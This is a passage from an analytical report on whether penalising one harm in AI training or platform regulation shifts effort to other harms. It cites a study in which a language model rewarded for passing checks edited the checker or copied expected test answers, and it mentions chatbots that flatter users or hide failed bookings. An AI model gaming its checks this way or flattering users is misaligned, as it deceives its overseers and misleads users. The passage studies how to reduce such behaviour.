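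### When a penalty affects other tasks

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that penalising one kind of cheating can reduce another. They gave models two files, one containing an arithmetic puzzle, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the other a program that checked the answer. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by editing either file, for example by making the checker accept any answer. Qwen2.5-7B was first trained on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. After reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the check, it cheated more than 96% of the time.

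The researchers then trained it with a penalty p. A correct solution earned 1, a cheat earned 1 − p and a failure earned 0. If the model can solve a puzzle honestly with probability s, and cheating always passes the check, cheating earns more on average when

s < 1 − p

With a penalty of 0.25, the model must solve more than 75% of puzzles before honest work earns more reward on average than cheating. A penalty of 0.75 lowers that threshold to 25%, which may explain why larger penalties worked better. The penalties brought cheating below 20%, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction not to edit the checker suppressed cheating faster, but with the stricter wording the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

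Khalifa and colleagues also tested the model on ordinary programming tasks, where cheating usually meant copying the expected answers from visible tests into the program. As the penalty in the puzzles increased, cheating fell from 38% to 15% of passing solutions on one set of tasks and from 14% to 3% on a harder set. The model's training had not penalized copying answers.

However, the original model had cheated in only 3% of passing solutions on the first set. Training without a penalty raised this to 38%. The penalty prevented about two-thirds of that increase (23 of 35 points), so the model still cheated more than it had before training.

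Harms to users differ from the puzzles in ways that limit what this implies. In the puzzles, every cheat involved editing a file, so comparing files caught them all. The penalty also covered every form of cheating in the training task, while a list of harms to users is rarely that complete. Even a complete list would need a way to detect each harm, and comparing files cannot identify flattery or emotional dependence.

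Honesty also earned the most reward in the puzzles whenever the model could find a solution, but users don't always reward it. In the failed-booking example, discouraging the trip would still earn the most reward even if lying carried a large penalty. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend beyond code. General safety examples did little to protect gameable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which is a reason to doubt that they do. Designers can reasonably expect a penalty's effect to spread only when the penalty covers nearly every form of the harm in training and the acceptable behaviour earns the most reward.

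### What companies have written down

According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude relied more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judging each situation. Askell and colleagues now prefer judgement in most cases, because rules "fail to anticipate every situation". They reserve fixed rules for a few extreme cases, such as helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. They think rules make most sense when mistakes would be severe, when judgement may be unreliable or when flexibility would invite manipulation.

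In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic leaves user well-being mostly to the model's judgement. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and shouldn't flatter people or encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic's example of a well-meant rule that could do harm is to recommend professional help whenever an emotional subject comes up. A model trained to do this even when it doesn't help might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to, and carry that priority into other situations. Anthropic believes that explaining its reasons makes good values more likely, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

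OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, relies more on a hierarchy. Some rules hold whatever a business or user asks, while others are defaults that businesses or users can change. OpenAI explained in the first version, published in 2024, that broad objectives give a direction but are often not specific enough to settle particular cases. In later versions, OpenAI tells the model not to be sycophantic, pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal, or encourage isolation or emotional reliance. So for user well-being, both companies combine a broad aim with a few named harms.

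Neither a list of prohibitions nor a broad objective can protect users if training rewards something else. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic when the company released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter users. A reviewer should ask which parts of the list or objective have a corresponding reward or launch test, and who can stop a launch when a model violates a part that has neither.

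### Named duties and general duties in law

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, mostly lists specific duties. Companies must tell people that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise believe it is human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. These duties are easy to check, and users harmed by a violation can sue, but a chatbot could display every reminder and then persuade a teenager to keep talking. An earlier version of the bill came closer to the underlying objective by also restricting unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging engagement, but legislators removed that part.

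The December 2025 draft of China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services combined both approaches. It required companies to give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and it barred them from making addiction, dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. A ban on a design goal covers tactics that no list names, but a company can describe its goal as user satisfaction. An inspector would therefore have to look at what the company's training and launch tests reward.

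The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes a more general duty on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and the assessment must consider the design of recommendation systems. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. If a guardrail shifted a system toward a new harm on a large scale, these duties could cover that harm even though no rule named it.

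Early enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act shows some strengths of both broad and specific duties. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching a programme that rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos, without first assessing the risks. No rule specifically banned such programmes. By August TikTok had agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal, which addressed the most obvious workaround. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, also broke the Act. But the Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaching more specific duties on misleading account checkmarks, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Specific breaches may be easier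 to prove. None of these cases included a measurement of whether users were better off afterwards, and California's first annual reports aren't due until July 2027.

Legal targets can themselves cause displacement. Douek (2020), in *Facebook's White Paper on the Future of Online Content Regulation*, summarises three examples that the company gave to lawmakers:

- If a law measures how quickly a platform responds to reports, the platform may define violations narrowly or make reporting harder.
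- If it measures how much harmful content a platform finds before users report it, the platform may neglect accuracy.
- If it requires removal within 24 hours of upload, the platform has less reason to look for older posts.

In each case, the company optimises for a proxy, the legal target. Bickert (2020) concluded in *Charting a Way Forward on Online Content Regulation* that governments should focus on holding platforms accountable for their systems and procedures. She was Facebook's vice president of content policy, and this approach would leave the company considerable freedom to define harm and choose remedies. The argument about incentives is still sound, but it applies equally to procedures, because a company can produce a thorough risk assessment and change nothing. Douek also points out that Facebook's published figures, such as the number of posts removed, created the same bad incentives.

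The white paper accepted that hard targets may be justified for the most urgent harms, such as coordinating a live attack, even if they lead platforms to remove more harmless posts by mistake.

### Matching the constraint to the harm

The choice between a list of prohibitions and a broad objective depends largely on four properties of the harm and its setting. A harm is severe if a single case can be irreversible. It is easy to detect if people applying the written rule usually agree and an automated system can match their judgments. It has many substitutes if a rerun of past rankings, or a comparison of trained models, shows that blocking it shifts most of the effort behind it to other harmful tactics. An optimiser is strong if it can try many alternatives between reviews or adapt to individual users.

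The table applies the arguments above to every combination. No experiment has tested the whole table, and the more cautious row is the better choice for borderline cases.

| Severity | Detection | Harmful substitutes | Optimiser | What this favours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Easy | Few | Either | A fixed prohibition | Known images of child abuse |
| Severe | Easy | Many | Either | A prohibition on the people or the whole subject, with regular samples of what replaces the content | A hate organisation's leaders |
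| Severe | Hard | Either | Strong | Approved options only, with no reward for approval or engagement | A chatbot talking to someone who may be suicidal |
| Severe | Hard | Either | Weak | A broad rule that trained people apply, with power to act on suspicion | Veiled threats in a small forum |
| Moderate | Easy | Few | Either | A specific prohibition or penalty | Misleading thumbnails |
| Moderate | Easy | Many | Strong | A change to what earns the reward, with the prohibition as a backup | A chatbot that hides failed bookings |
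| Moderate | Easy | Many | Weak | A specific prohibition, with samples of what replaces the content | Respelled hashtags on a small site |
| Moderate | Hard | Either | Strong | A broad objective, checked by a measure that training doesn't reward | Flattery and emotional reliance |
| Moderate | Hard | Either | Weak | A written principle and human judgement | Unkind comments in a local group |
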